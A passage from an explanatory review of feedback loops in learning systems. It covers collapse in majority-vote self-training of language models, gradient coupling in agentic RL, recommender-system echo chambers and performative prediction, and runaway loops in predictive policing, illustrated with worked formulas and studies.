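At p = 0.6 the drift is +0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048, so on each problem the model moves towards the answer it already gives more often. The drift is strongest, at 0.096, when p is about 0.79, or z = ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.317. Above that it weakens, because the model rarely samples the other answer and has little left to change.

### A weight that all the problems share

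Now take N such problems and let the logit of problem i be

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The weight uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, while v affects all of them. In a language model, v could stand for a tendency to answer 0. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. With step size η, the average change per update is

change in zᵢ = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average F over all problems)

Only the first term contains 1/N, because training visits each problem in a fraction of steps but updates v at every step. The coupling λ is squared because each problem moves v in proportion to λ, and v then moves each logit in proportion to λ.

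Suppose half the problems start at z = 0.5 and half at z = −0.5. Their drifts cancel, so v stays at 0 and each problem sharpens on its own. If chance variation in sampling then raises every logit by 0.1, to 0.6 and −0.4, the drifts become +0.067 and −0.047. Their average is +0.010, so v rises and adds to the initial increase.

The same nudge has the opposite effect on problems where the learner's answer is nearly settled. It moves logits of 2 and −2 to 2.1 and −1.9, where the drifts are +0.076 and −0.084. Their average is −0.004, which pushes v back. Growth changes to damping at a logit size of 1.317, where the drift peaks.

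### The critical number of problems

Whether the problems collapse depends on how much the nudge grows before they become decided. Let a be the size of each problem's own logit, w the shared nudge, F the drift, and F′ its slope. While w is small, each update adds (η/N)F(a) to a and ηλ²F′(a)w to w. The loop gain for the nudge is 1 + ηλ²F′(a), which does not depend on N. With more problems, each one takes longer to become decided, so the nudge has more updates in which to grow.

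Dividing the growth of w by the growth of a removes the step size and the time:

d(ln w)/da = λ²N · F′(a)/F(a)

Adding this up from the starting confidence a to the point where the drift reaches its peak, F* = 0.096, gives the total amplification on a logarithmic scale:

Λ = λ²N · ln[F*/F(a)]

A nudge that starts at size δ, called the seed, reaches a size of about 1 when δ · e^Λ = 1. That is large enough to reverse the problems that preferred the other answer, so the critical number of problems is roughly

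N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

For λ = 0.2, a = 0.5 and a seed of 0.01, the initial drift is 0.0576, so F*/F(a) is 1.67, and its logarithm is 0.514. The seed has to grow a hundredfold, and ln(100) is 4.61. The critical number is 4.61/(0.04 × 0.514), or about 224.

| Number of problems | Growth of the nudge | Estimated final size, from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.9 times | 0.02 |
| 128 | 14 times | 0.14 |
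| 224 | 100 times | 1 |
| 512 | about 37,000 times | far beyond 1 |

The formula holds only for small nudges, so the last row means just that collapse is practically certain.

The estimate of 224 is too high, partly because a smaller nudge is enough. When Ding solved the equations without sampling noise, a seed of 0.01 caused collapse at Λ = 3.60 (175 problems) rather than 4.61. In simulations where sampling noise supplied the seed, the threshold was about 2.6, or 128 problems at this coupling, although the runs with λ = 0.2 collapsed at about 100. Stronger coupling also lets more sampling noise into v, which makes the seed larger.

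The match with the 128 problems in He and colleagues' experiment is a coincidence, because λ = 0.2 is an arbitrary choice here and Ding did not measure λ in a language model.

### What the simulations tested

The simulated learner sampled answers, took votes and trained on small batches. Its preferences were split evenly between + and −, and 80 per cent were correct. With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, half of the runs collapsed at about 536 problems. In collapsed runs, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

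With 584 problems, sampling noise alone determined which of the runs with identical settings collapsed. The outcome was settled within about 100 passes through the problems. This is another mixture of the two kinds of divergence, because the nudge grows until it reverses answers and its sign determines which answer wins.

Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60. Making the batch 16 times as large raised it only 2.2 times, because batch size affects the seed and the critical number depends on the seed's logarithm. Adam, an adaptive training method, tolerated about nine times as many problems at λ = 0.2.

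When every problem started with a logit of 1.4 or more, none of the answers changed, even in much longer runs. The language models that He and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern. A base model with 1.5 billion weights started out less certain, and by step 200 almost none of its rewards were correct. For a related model with more prior training on worked solutions, the share of correct rewards stayed above 80 per cent.

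Ding also added a protective coupling, in which sharpening the model's answer to one problem makes it more confident in its own answers to the others. With enough of this coupling, no run collapsed at any size up to 32,768 problems. This may be one reason adding data need not always be dangerous.

These simulations have the shared weight built in. They show that the formula approximates the noisy version of the model well, but they don't show that language models collapse for this reason.

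### Removing and restoring the shared direction

For a more independent test, Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Given six digits, it had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, it was right 82 to 92 per cent of the time. It then trained on its own majority votes.

One version of the network had no direction that could push every problem towards the same answer. It computed one output for the six digits and another with the two halves swapped, then subtracted the second from the first, so any change that raised both outputs equally cancelled out. This design suits the task because swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable bias after the subtraction.

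At a strength of 1 in the table, an update on one problem moves every other problem's logit through the bias as far as it moves that problem's own logit through the rest of the network. A run counted as collapsed if more than three quarters of the problems ended with the same answer.

| Network | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 190 of 252 |
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Shared direction restored at strength 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
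| Shared direction restored at strength 1 or 3 | 335 of 336 |

This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the collapse in this network. The subtraction also increased the network's protective coupling, which by itself could have explained the absence of collapse (0 of 168). But restoring the bias brought the collapse back while leaving that coupling almost unchanged. In the ordinary network, larger training sets and less confident starts generally made collapse more frequent, as they did in the language models.

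Predicting which runs would collapse was harder. Using couplings measured in the starting networks, Ding's simulation predicted an average collapse risk of 46 per cent, but 71 per cent of runs collapsed. For each network setting and training-set size, Ding checked whether the prediction and the outcome fell on the same side of one half. They did in 71 per cent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 per cent. The simulation was much better at ranking the risks. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run about 87 per cent of the time, mostly because it separated out the networks without a shared direction.

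The difficulty arises partly because couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the problems. But another network, whose couplings changed little, collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though the formula predicted almost no amplification.

Preventing the network from giving every input the same answer did not preserve accuracy either. Ding rewarded an ordinary network for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. With a strong enough bonus, none of 24 runs collapsed by the definition above, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had become confident in an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs evenly. Once the bonus suppressed the first shared direction, others became dominant.

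Ding's single-author preprint includes no experiments on a pretrained language model, so its explanation of the threshold between 128 and 512 problems is a hypothesis that fits the pattern.

### Wrong votes that cancel

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured how majority-vote errors combine in real language models. It compared the updates computed from correct labels and from majority votes on the same sampled answers. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, within measurement error, although many votes were wrong.

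The errors cancelled because they had little in common, just as rounding differences of random sign mostly cancel over a long answer. Randomly flipping up to 30 per cent of the correct labels left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by one rule for all problems ruined the direction. That rule penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

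These results support the claim that shared errors matter most, but they show that such errors were negligible at the start of training and at the later checkpoints examined, including steps 10 and 20. This need not contradict Ding's model, because in a population with evenly divided preferences the errors also cancel at first, and the instability appears only after a small push. One could test this directly by pushing a language model slightly towards one answer and checking whether majority-vote training pushes it further.

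Wilson and colleagues also found strong coupling between problems. In one model, a training step on a problem changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step on a different problem did. They did not separate coupling that pushes all answers together from coupling that sharpens each problem's own answer, so the measurement does not give a value for λ.

### Gradient coupling between similar actions

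Shared weights can preserve mistakes even when an outside checker supplies the reward. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, studied language models that complete tasks over many steps, such as finding and moving objects in a text-based household. Trained models often kept repeating useless actions. Some of these actions occurred more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so training should have discouraged them on average. The reward they shared in successful attempts therefore doesn't seem to explain why they persisted.

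Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s without the flawed action and s − r with it, and the model takes the action with probability q. The average success rate is s − qr, so an attempt with the action does worse than average by r(1 − q). Multiplying by how often the action occurs gives its average advantage:

−qr(1 − q)

With r = 0.2, the correction has a strength of 0.05 at q = 0.5 and 0.018 at both q = 0.1 and q = 0.9. It weakens at high q because nearly every attempt contains the mistake, which leaves few better attempts for comparison.

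Rewarding good actions in similar situations can make a flawed action more probable, because the actions depend on shared weights, which is also what produces churn. Liu and colleagues call this gradient coupling and model it as a constant upward push. A rise in the flawed action's probability, q, strengthens the correction when q is below 0.5 and weakens it when q is above 0.5, a range they call the danger zone.

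The probability above which an action keeps becoming more likely can differ from one half. With r = 0.2 and a push of 0.03, the two forces balance at q = 0.18 and q = 0.82. An action whose probability starts at 0.6 falls to 0.18, while one that starts at 0.85 keeps rising. If the push exceeds 0.05, it outweighs the correction at every probability. The push may also fade during training, because the advantage of good actions shrinks as they become nearly certain.

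The vulnerable range differs from the one in Ding's model, where undecided problems amplify a nudge and decided ones damp it. A majority vote reinforces whatever the model already prefers, whereas an outside reward works against a flawed preference, but only while the model still tries alternatives often enough to reveal the flaw.

Liu and colleagues confirmed that training on one action changed the probability of similar actions, most strongly when the action was the same and only the situation differed. To separate good actions from bad ones inside the network, they also trained the model to judge whether an action was good. On unfamiliar kinds of household task, this raised the success rate from 69.7 to 81.5 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 85.1 to 89.8 per cent for one with 7 billion. A separate language model supplied some of the judgements used in training, so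 part of the gain may come from this extra information.

Making mistakes less probable before GRPO starts should also help. With ordinary GRPO, the larger model succeeded in 85.1 per cent of the unfamiliar tasks when it was first trained on 300 example attempts, and in 48.4 per cent when it wasn't. The examples also taught the model how to do the tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from making mistakes less probable.

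## Recommender systems that learn from clicks on their own recommendations

A recommender system learns about people, who may change in response to what it shows them. In the cases so far, a learner's choices changed its data but not the thing it was learning about. For example, option A's average reward stayed at 0.6 however long the greedy learner avoided it.

A recommender system shows each user the items (videos, songs or products) that it predicts she will like most, and it trains its next predictions on her clicks.

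Suppose a user clicks on 30 per cent of the cooking videos she sees and 25 per cent of the sports videos. If she happens to skip a few early cooking videos and the system's estimate for cooking falls to 20 per cent, it shows her only sports and never corrects the estimate. Her interests have not changed; the system has stopped showing cooking for the same reason the greedy learner stopped choosing A. Now suppose the estimates are correct, but each sports video makes her slightly keener on sports, until she clicks on 40 per cent of them. The system then shows her more sports videos because its estimates are accurate.

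A record of what the system showed looks much the same whether the system's estimate is wrong or her taste has changed. Showing her a few randomly chosen videos would reveal which had happened. If only the estimate is wrong, she still clicks on 30 per cent of cooking videos and 25 per cent of sports videos, whereas if her taste has changed, her click rate for sports has risen. The random videos would also correct the wrong estimate, but they would not undo the change in taste.

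### Interests that reinforce themselves

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes filter bubbles, in which the system narrows what it shows, from echo chambers, in which repeated exposure strengthens the user's own likes or dislikes. Its theory is mainly about echo chambers.

A user's interest in an item can be modeled as a number m, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. Each time the system shows the item, m may change. Interests are weakly degenerate if their distance from the starting values is certain to exceed any given limit at some time, even if it later shrinks. They are strongly degenerate if the distance is certain to eventually exceed any given limit and stay above it.

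In the simplest version, each showing changes the interest by a fixed rule:

m(t+1) = (1 + k) · m(t) + b

This is the linear loop with a loop gain of 1 + k and with errors measured from the balance point −b/k. With k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, the balance point is 1. An interest that starts at 1.01 rises and one that starts at 0.99 falls, and after 49 showings each is more than 1 away from the balance point. The sign of the initial difference determines whether the user ends up loving or hating the item, and its size determines how long this takes. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, the balance point is still 1, but both interests return to it.

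Jiang and colleagues also consider interests that change partly at random. Weak degeneracy then requires only that the interest always has some probability of rising when it is above some threshold, and some probability of falling when it is below. A coin toss that moves m up or down by 0.01 meets this condition. The coin toss reinforces nothing, but a long enough run of heads or tails will eventually carry m past any limit. Strong degeneracy is more informative. It also requires that the steps are limited in size and that the interest rises on average when it is high and falls on average when it is low, by an amount that never fades to zero.

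In the simulation, a system shows one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicks on a shown item with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is her interest in it. A click raises m by δ, and not clicking lowers it by δ, so the average change per showing is δ(2p − 1). With δ = 0.01, an interest of 1 rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing, and an interest of −1 falls by the same amount.

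Jiang and colleagues drew δ for each item at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They state that interest in every item must go to infinity, but their condition for strong degeneracy holds only where δ is positive. For the items with negative δ, about half of the total, a click lowers interest, and on average interest is pushed back towards zero.

They compared five recommenders. The "oracle" is given the user's exact current interests and shows her five favourites. The "optimal oracle" is given every δ and shows the items with the highest values. Two standard learners, Thompson sampling and UCB, estimate the click rates and give uncertain items extra chances to be shown. The fifth recommender picks at random. The optimal oracle moved the user's interests fastest, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. Under every recommender except random choice, the recommendations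 and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items.

The two recommenders with perfect knowledge therefore moved the user's interests furthest. In this model the user's actual interest grows, rather than an error in the system's estimate of it, and a more accurate system only follows that interest more closely.

### Exploration and new items

Exploration can speed up or slow down the drift in users' interests. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the oracle's ranking, interests drifted faster. Without noise, the oracle keeps showing the items that began on top and misses others that reinforce themselves more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift, but even random recommendations did not stop it, because each item shown can still change the user's interest in it.

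If repeated exposure causes the problem, a system can avoid it by limiting how often it shows each item, which requires a steady supply of new items. Jiang and colleagues let the pool of items grow at different rates over 10,000 steps, still with five recommendations per step. The average number of showings per item in the table follows from the size of the pool.

| Growth of the pool | Final number of items | Average showings per item | Recommenders that stopped the drift |
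|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | None |
| With the square root of time | 600 | 83 | Random, UCB |
| In proportion to time | 50,100 | 1 | Random, UCB, Thompson sampling |

The two oracles kept recommending their top-rated items and caused drift at every growth rate. With square-root growth (the middle row), the average number of showings still rises without limit, so the drift may just have been too slow to see in 10,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues argue that the pool has to grow at least in proportion to time to prevent drift.

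A large video platform may well add items that fast. But an item in this model can also be a whole category, such as sports, and new categories are much rarer than new videos.

The model has one user and treats her interest in each item as unrelated to her interest in the others. Jiang and colleagues also point out that nobody can observe interests directly, so testing the theory requires a good substitute for them.

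### Users who follow the prediction

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object to treating items as unrelated, because most recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their model uses matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score s, and the predicted probability that the user likes the item is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The system shows high-scoring items more often, but not exclusively.

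The crucial assumption is that the user's true probability of liking an item is always slightly higher than predicted if the score is positive, and slightly lower if it is negative. Training on her responses therefore moves the score further from zero. Her true probability then becomes slightly more extreme than the new prediction.

With a single item, a step size of 1 and a moderately impressionable user (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), an average update moves a score of 0.1 to 0.155 and a score of −0.1 to −0.155. Very close to zero, the loop gain is about 1.58. The gain falls as opinions become firmer, and a score of 2 rises by only 0.005. So even an arbitrarily small difference from zero grows quickly at first, and its sign determines whether the user comes to like or dislike the item.

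Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this holds generally in their model. If the items are varied enough, the only equilibrium is a score of zero for every item, and it is unstable. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, each average update moves every non-zero score further from zero without changing its sign.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the user's taste follows the system's prediction. If an error changed a score from 0.1 to −0.1, the user in the model would immediately start to dislike the item. A real user with some taste of her own would keep clicking on it, and her clicks would push the score back up. The model leaves out this correction, so it shows what happens if users' tastes follow predictions, but not whether they do.

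The simulations used artificial items as well as films and songs from two public collections of ratings. The more strongly the system favoured high scores, the more its recommendations concentrated on items similar to the user's initial favourites. Even when only 0.1 per cent of the items were of a problematic kind, a user with some initial affinity for them saw them with increasing probability, because similar but acceptable items led the system towards them. Smaller updates to the user's list of numbers slowed the whole process.

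### Fixed tastes and repeated training

A recommender can also narrow what people do without changing what they like. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed while the recommender's estimates of those tastes changed. Ten new items were added each round, and each user chose one item by weighing how attractive it looked against its place in the list. An item in tenth place had to look 6.3 times as attractive as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

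The study compared two training schedules. In one, the system trained once, after 50 rounds without recommendations, and then made recommendations for 50 more. In the other, it started recommending after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90, on data increasingly shaped by its own recommendations.

To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the system considered most similar, then calculated what share of the items chosen by either user had been chosen by both. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

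When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal. The excess grew with each cycle, without a matching increase in how much users enjoyed their choices. The users who lost the most enjoyment generally became the most similar to their partners. Pairing users at random gave the same overall result.

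The two schedules also start with different amounts of unaffected data, 50 rounds and ten, so the number of cycles may not explain the whole contrast. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the data to offset the influence of earlier recommendations. The weighting made users less alike and increased their enjoyment, which supports the idea that the loop through the data causes some of the harm.

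*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports another simulation, in which repeated feedback cycles strengthened an existing bias towards popular items. The effect was larger for women, who were a minority in the data and had supplied fewer ratings.

None of these simulations compares two runs that differ only by a small perturbation. They show recommendations or interests moving away from a starting point or an ideal, which could happen the same way in every run. Chaney and colleagues averaged their results over ten random communities, which hides whether different items became popular in each.

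### The same songs, different hits

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) made that comparison with real people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants rated the songs they played and could download them.

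The site randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The social condition had eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero.

In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In the second, participants in the social worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

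In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent condition. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured this unpredictability by the average difference in a song's market share between pairs of worlds. If a song takes 2, 5 and 8 per cent of downloads in three worlds, the differences are 3, 3 and 6 points, and the average is 4. Chance differences in who joined each world would produce some of this variation, so they estimated that part by repeatedly splitting the independent participants into random halves. The social worlds differed by significantly more than those halves did. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment.

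Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

This is run divergence from matching starts, driven by early downloads that attract later ones, as in urn models where drawing a ball adds another of the same colour. But the experiment tested social influence, not a learned recommender, since no program estimated anyone's tastes. Each person also took part only once, so the results do not cover interests that change over repeated visits. The second experiment comes closer because it ranked songs by downloads, which is the simplest kind of recommendation. Its list both showed which songs were popular and made them easier to reach, so comparing the two experiments does not show how much of the increase came from position alone.

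### When repeated retraining settles

The worlds diverged because choices responded strongly to earlier choices. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a limit below which such a response does no lasting harm. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

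One of their examples involves a feature X that is either +1 or −1. In a recommender, it could mark a video as sports or cooking. A model with one weight θ predicts a click with probability 1/2 + θX and decides how prominently to place the video. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the user's real leaning and ε measures how strongly the placement affects her clicks. If the system refits the model to plenty of new data, the best weight is

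θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and a starting weight of 0, successive retrainings move the weight to 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and it eventually settles at μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.143. If two runs share μ and ε but their weights differ by e before a retraining, they differ by ε · e after it. The response ε is therefore the loop gain, and a perturbation fades only if |ε| is below 1.

In this example the perturbation always fades, because a probability cannot exceed 1, which keeps ε below one half. Outcomes such as minutes watched have no such limit, so the table applies the same equation to larger responses, starting from a perturbation of 0.01.

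| ε | After one retraining | After two | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.0009 | 0.00000006 |
| −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.011 | 0.0121 | 0.026 |
| −1.1 | −0.011 | 0.0121 | 0.026 |

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. Let c be the smallest curvature of the loss, and let L be the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance between two models by at most εL/c, so retraining settles on a single model if ε is below c/L. Curvature matters because the more sharply the loss curves around its minimum, the less a small shift in the data moves that minimum. When the loss is the squared error of a single predicted number, c and L are both 2, and the condition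 is again that ε is below 1.

Retraining does not always settle on the model with the smallest prediction error. In the click example, it settles on a weight of 0.143, but the error is smallest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The larger weight exaggerates the user's leaning, but it also changes the placement of videos in a way that makes her clicks easier to predict. Retraining does not reach this weight because each round fits the latest data as if changing the weight would not change the data.

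If the loss has no curvature at all, even a tiny response of the data to the model prevents retraining from settling. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a weight between −1 and 1, a loss equal to the outcome times the weight, and an outcome of ε times the previous weight. The best weight is −1 when the outcome is positive and +1 when it is negative. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 therefore move to −1 and +1 at the first retraining and swap places at each later one. This is direction-driven divergence, because only the sign of the starting weight matters.

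For a similar reason, the theorem does not apply to many recommenders. If a system shows only its top five items, a tiny change in the scores can replace one item with another and change the data abruptly. Kalimeris and colleagues note that matrix factorisation often fails the theorem's conditions. The theory also applies only if the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't cover lasting changes in taste like those in Jiang and colleagues' model, where a user reacts differently to the same recommendations after a month of watching sports.

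*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proved that retraining settles in a wider class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the equation above, suppose each retraining uses equal amounts of data from the last two models. At ε = −1.1, where the weight overshot further each round with only the latest data, errors now shrink by about a quarter per round on average, because averaging cancels errors that alternate in sign. At ε = 1.1 the errors keep pushing the same way, so they don't cancel and still grow by about 7 per cent per round in the long run.

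### A sleep reminder that kept people watching

Field experiments can show whether a change in recommendations has lasting effects on real users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users and compared them with a control group.

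The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's earlier underestimate of how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so they rarely produced the clicks that could correct the estimate. The campaign supplied those clicks, and the recommender kept showing related videos afterwards. The loop thus corrected the error, which made the platform harder to stop using. On this account, the campaign worked like the exploratory trials that bring a greedy learner back to option A.

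The random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase, but it is less clear that the recommender's learning made the increase last, because the same users also watched different videos and stayed up later. As evidence for learning, Luo and colleagues cite later changes in the kinds of video shown and differences between users who had previously seen many celebrity videos and those who had seen few. Both could also arise if users had acquired a new taste and the recommender had followed it.

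A third group could separate the two explanations. Its members would see the campaign, but the recommender would not train on their responses to it. Any lasting increase in that group would have to come from the users. Large platforms can run tests with many groups. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which the company randomly replaced some recommendations with titles from a chosen category.

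An effect can last for weeks even if the loop gain is below 1. If an initial increase shrank by a fifth every week, 41 per cent of it would remain after four weeks.

Kalimeris and colleagues report a field experiment at Facebook that reduced recommendations of a type of video some users were already seeing often. They selected users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week. For 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, while a control group of the same size kept the normal ranking. The treated users saw progressively fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. The normal ranking had therefore been showing these users more of this material than was best for engagement. The experiment tested a remedy, but did not measure whether the recommendation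 loop had strengthened anyone's interest in these videos in the first place.

### Audits and users who decline

Most audits of recommenders are done from outside the platform, often with automated accounts that follow recommendations. Their results conflict. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study of YouTube that found a filter bubble, strongest for right-leaning users. It also describes a study of 800 political channels by Ledwich and Zaitsev, which found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral material over radical content. In a third study, following the recommendations led from sad videos to happier ones.

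Automated accounts can also mislead because they accept whatever the system offers. Audits that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content by other routes, such as links from other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) try to explain this discrepancy in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*.

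*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* explains the puzzle with a simulation in which people choose among recommendations according to their own fixed preferences. More extreme topics appeal to fewer users. A program that accepts every recommendation can drift into these niches, but most simulated users decline the extreme items, and the recommender learns from their choices to offer fewer. This feedback is corrective because the users' tastes do not shift toward the recommender's predictions. The result depends on that assumption as much as Kalimeris and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that tastes do shift.

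A recommender can also over-represent some content without a feedback loop. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared the share of items with content warnings in users' histories with their share in a single set of recommendations. On film data, recommending the most popular titles increased that share the most, while one form of matrix factorisation reduced it. On a second dataset, random recommendations produced the largest increase, although they involve no learning. Finding a higher share of such content in recommendations than in a user's history is therefore not enough to show a feedback loop.

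*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites a 2025 paper by Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues on YouTube recommendation experiments that measured opinion directly. The paper's title reports "limited polarization effects" from short-term exposure to filter bubbles, which is evidence against a large immediate effect on users. The long-run effect could still be large or small. A shift that grew by 1 per cent per session would take 70 sessions to double, and one that shrank by 1 per cent would take 69 to halve, so either would be very hard to detect in a short experiment. To distinguish a growing shift from a shrinking one, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and regularly show them some randomly chosen items, to tell a change in taste from a change in the recommendations.

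## Police patrols sent where past patrols recorded crime

Police records depend on both where crimes happen and where officers look, just as click records depend on both what users like and what the system shows them. Predictive policing software uses police records to forecast where crime will occur, and commanders send patrols there, which add new incidents to the records. If a force patrols one district twice as often as another with the same amount of crime, its officers will find about twice as many incidents there, and a forecast based on those incidents will rate the district as twice as dangerous.

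Police data includes incidents that officers come across on patrol (discovered incidents) and incidents that residents phone in (reported incidents). Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the patrols went, so the feedback loop is stronger when discovered incidents make up more of the data.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined PredPol, a program used by the Los Angeles police and other US forces. PredPol's designers had published its algorithm, which treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks:

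expected rate = background rate + sum over past incidents of θω · e^(−ω · days since the incident)

With θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, an incident immediately raises the expected rate in its area by 0.03 per day. The increase halves about every week and adds 0.3 expected incidents in total. The formula gives an incident the same weight whether a resident reported it or a patrol found it.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records from 2010 and 2011. They estimated actual drug use without relying on the police by combining a national drug-use survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents built from census data. *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, in Science News, reports that estimated drug use was roughly even across racial groups. But the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people and concentrated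 patrols in West Oakland and along International Boulevard.

That imbalance arises without feedback, because the algorithm reproduces the pattern in the old records. Lum and Isaac then simulated the feedback loop by adding the incidents that patrols discovered to the data. The predictions moved far from the estimated drug use, and the algorithm kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

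One weakness of the comparison is that the survey estimates where drug users live, which may differ from where people buy, sell or use drugs. The study also shows only what could have happened in Oakland, because the city's police turned the software down.

### An urn with no favourite colour

The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows how early luck can decide a long-run outcome. The urn might start with one red and one black ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour.

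The table shows two urns that differ only in their first draw. Each later draw uses the same random number for both urns, and the ball drawn is red if that number is below the urn's current share of red balls.

| Draw | Random number | First urn | Second urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (draws differ) | 2 red, 1 black | 1 red, 2 black |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3 red, 1 black | 1 red, 3 black |
| 3 | 0.35 | 4 red, 1 black | 1 red, 4 black |
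| 4 | 0.90 | 4 red, 2 black | 1 red, 5 black |
| 5 | 0.20 | 5 red, 2 black | 1 red, 6 black |
| 6 | 0.50 | 6 red, 2 black | 1 red, 7 black |

Red now makes up 75 per cent of the first urn and 12.5 per cent of the second. On average, further draws leave these shares unchanged. In the first urn, the next draw raises the red share to 7/9 with probability 3/4 and lowers it to 6/9 with probability 1/4, which averages to 75 per cent. New balls also tend to change the share less as the urn fills. Once an urn holds 800 balls, one draw moves the share by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

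The shares therefore settle at levels that depend heavily on the first few draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

### Two districts and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrols with such an urn. Red balls stand for incidents recorded in district A and black balls for incidents recorded in district B. Each day, an officer draws a ball and visits the matching district. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

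If the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district, this is a Pólya urn that stays unchanged on days when she finds nothing. The long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the initial incident counts. With 60 past incidents in A and 40 in B, A's long-run share averages 60 per cent and usually lies between 50 and 70. With only three and two past incidents, the average is still 60 per cent, but the share can end up almost anywhere. So if A has more recorded incidents only because police used to patrol it more, the loop on average keeps that imbalance the same size.

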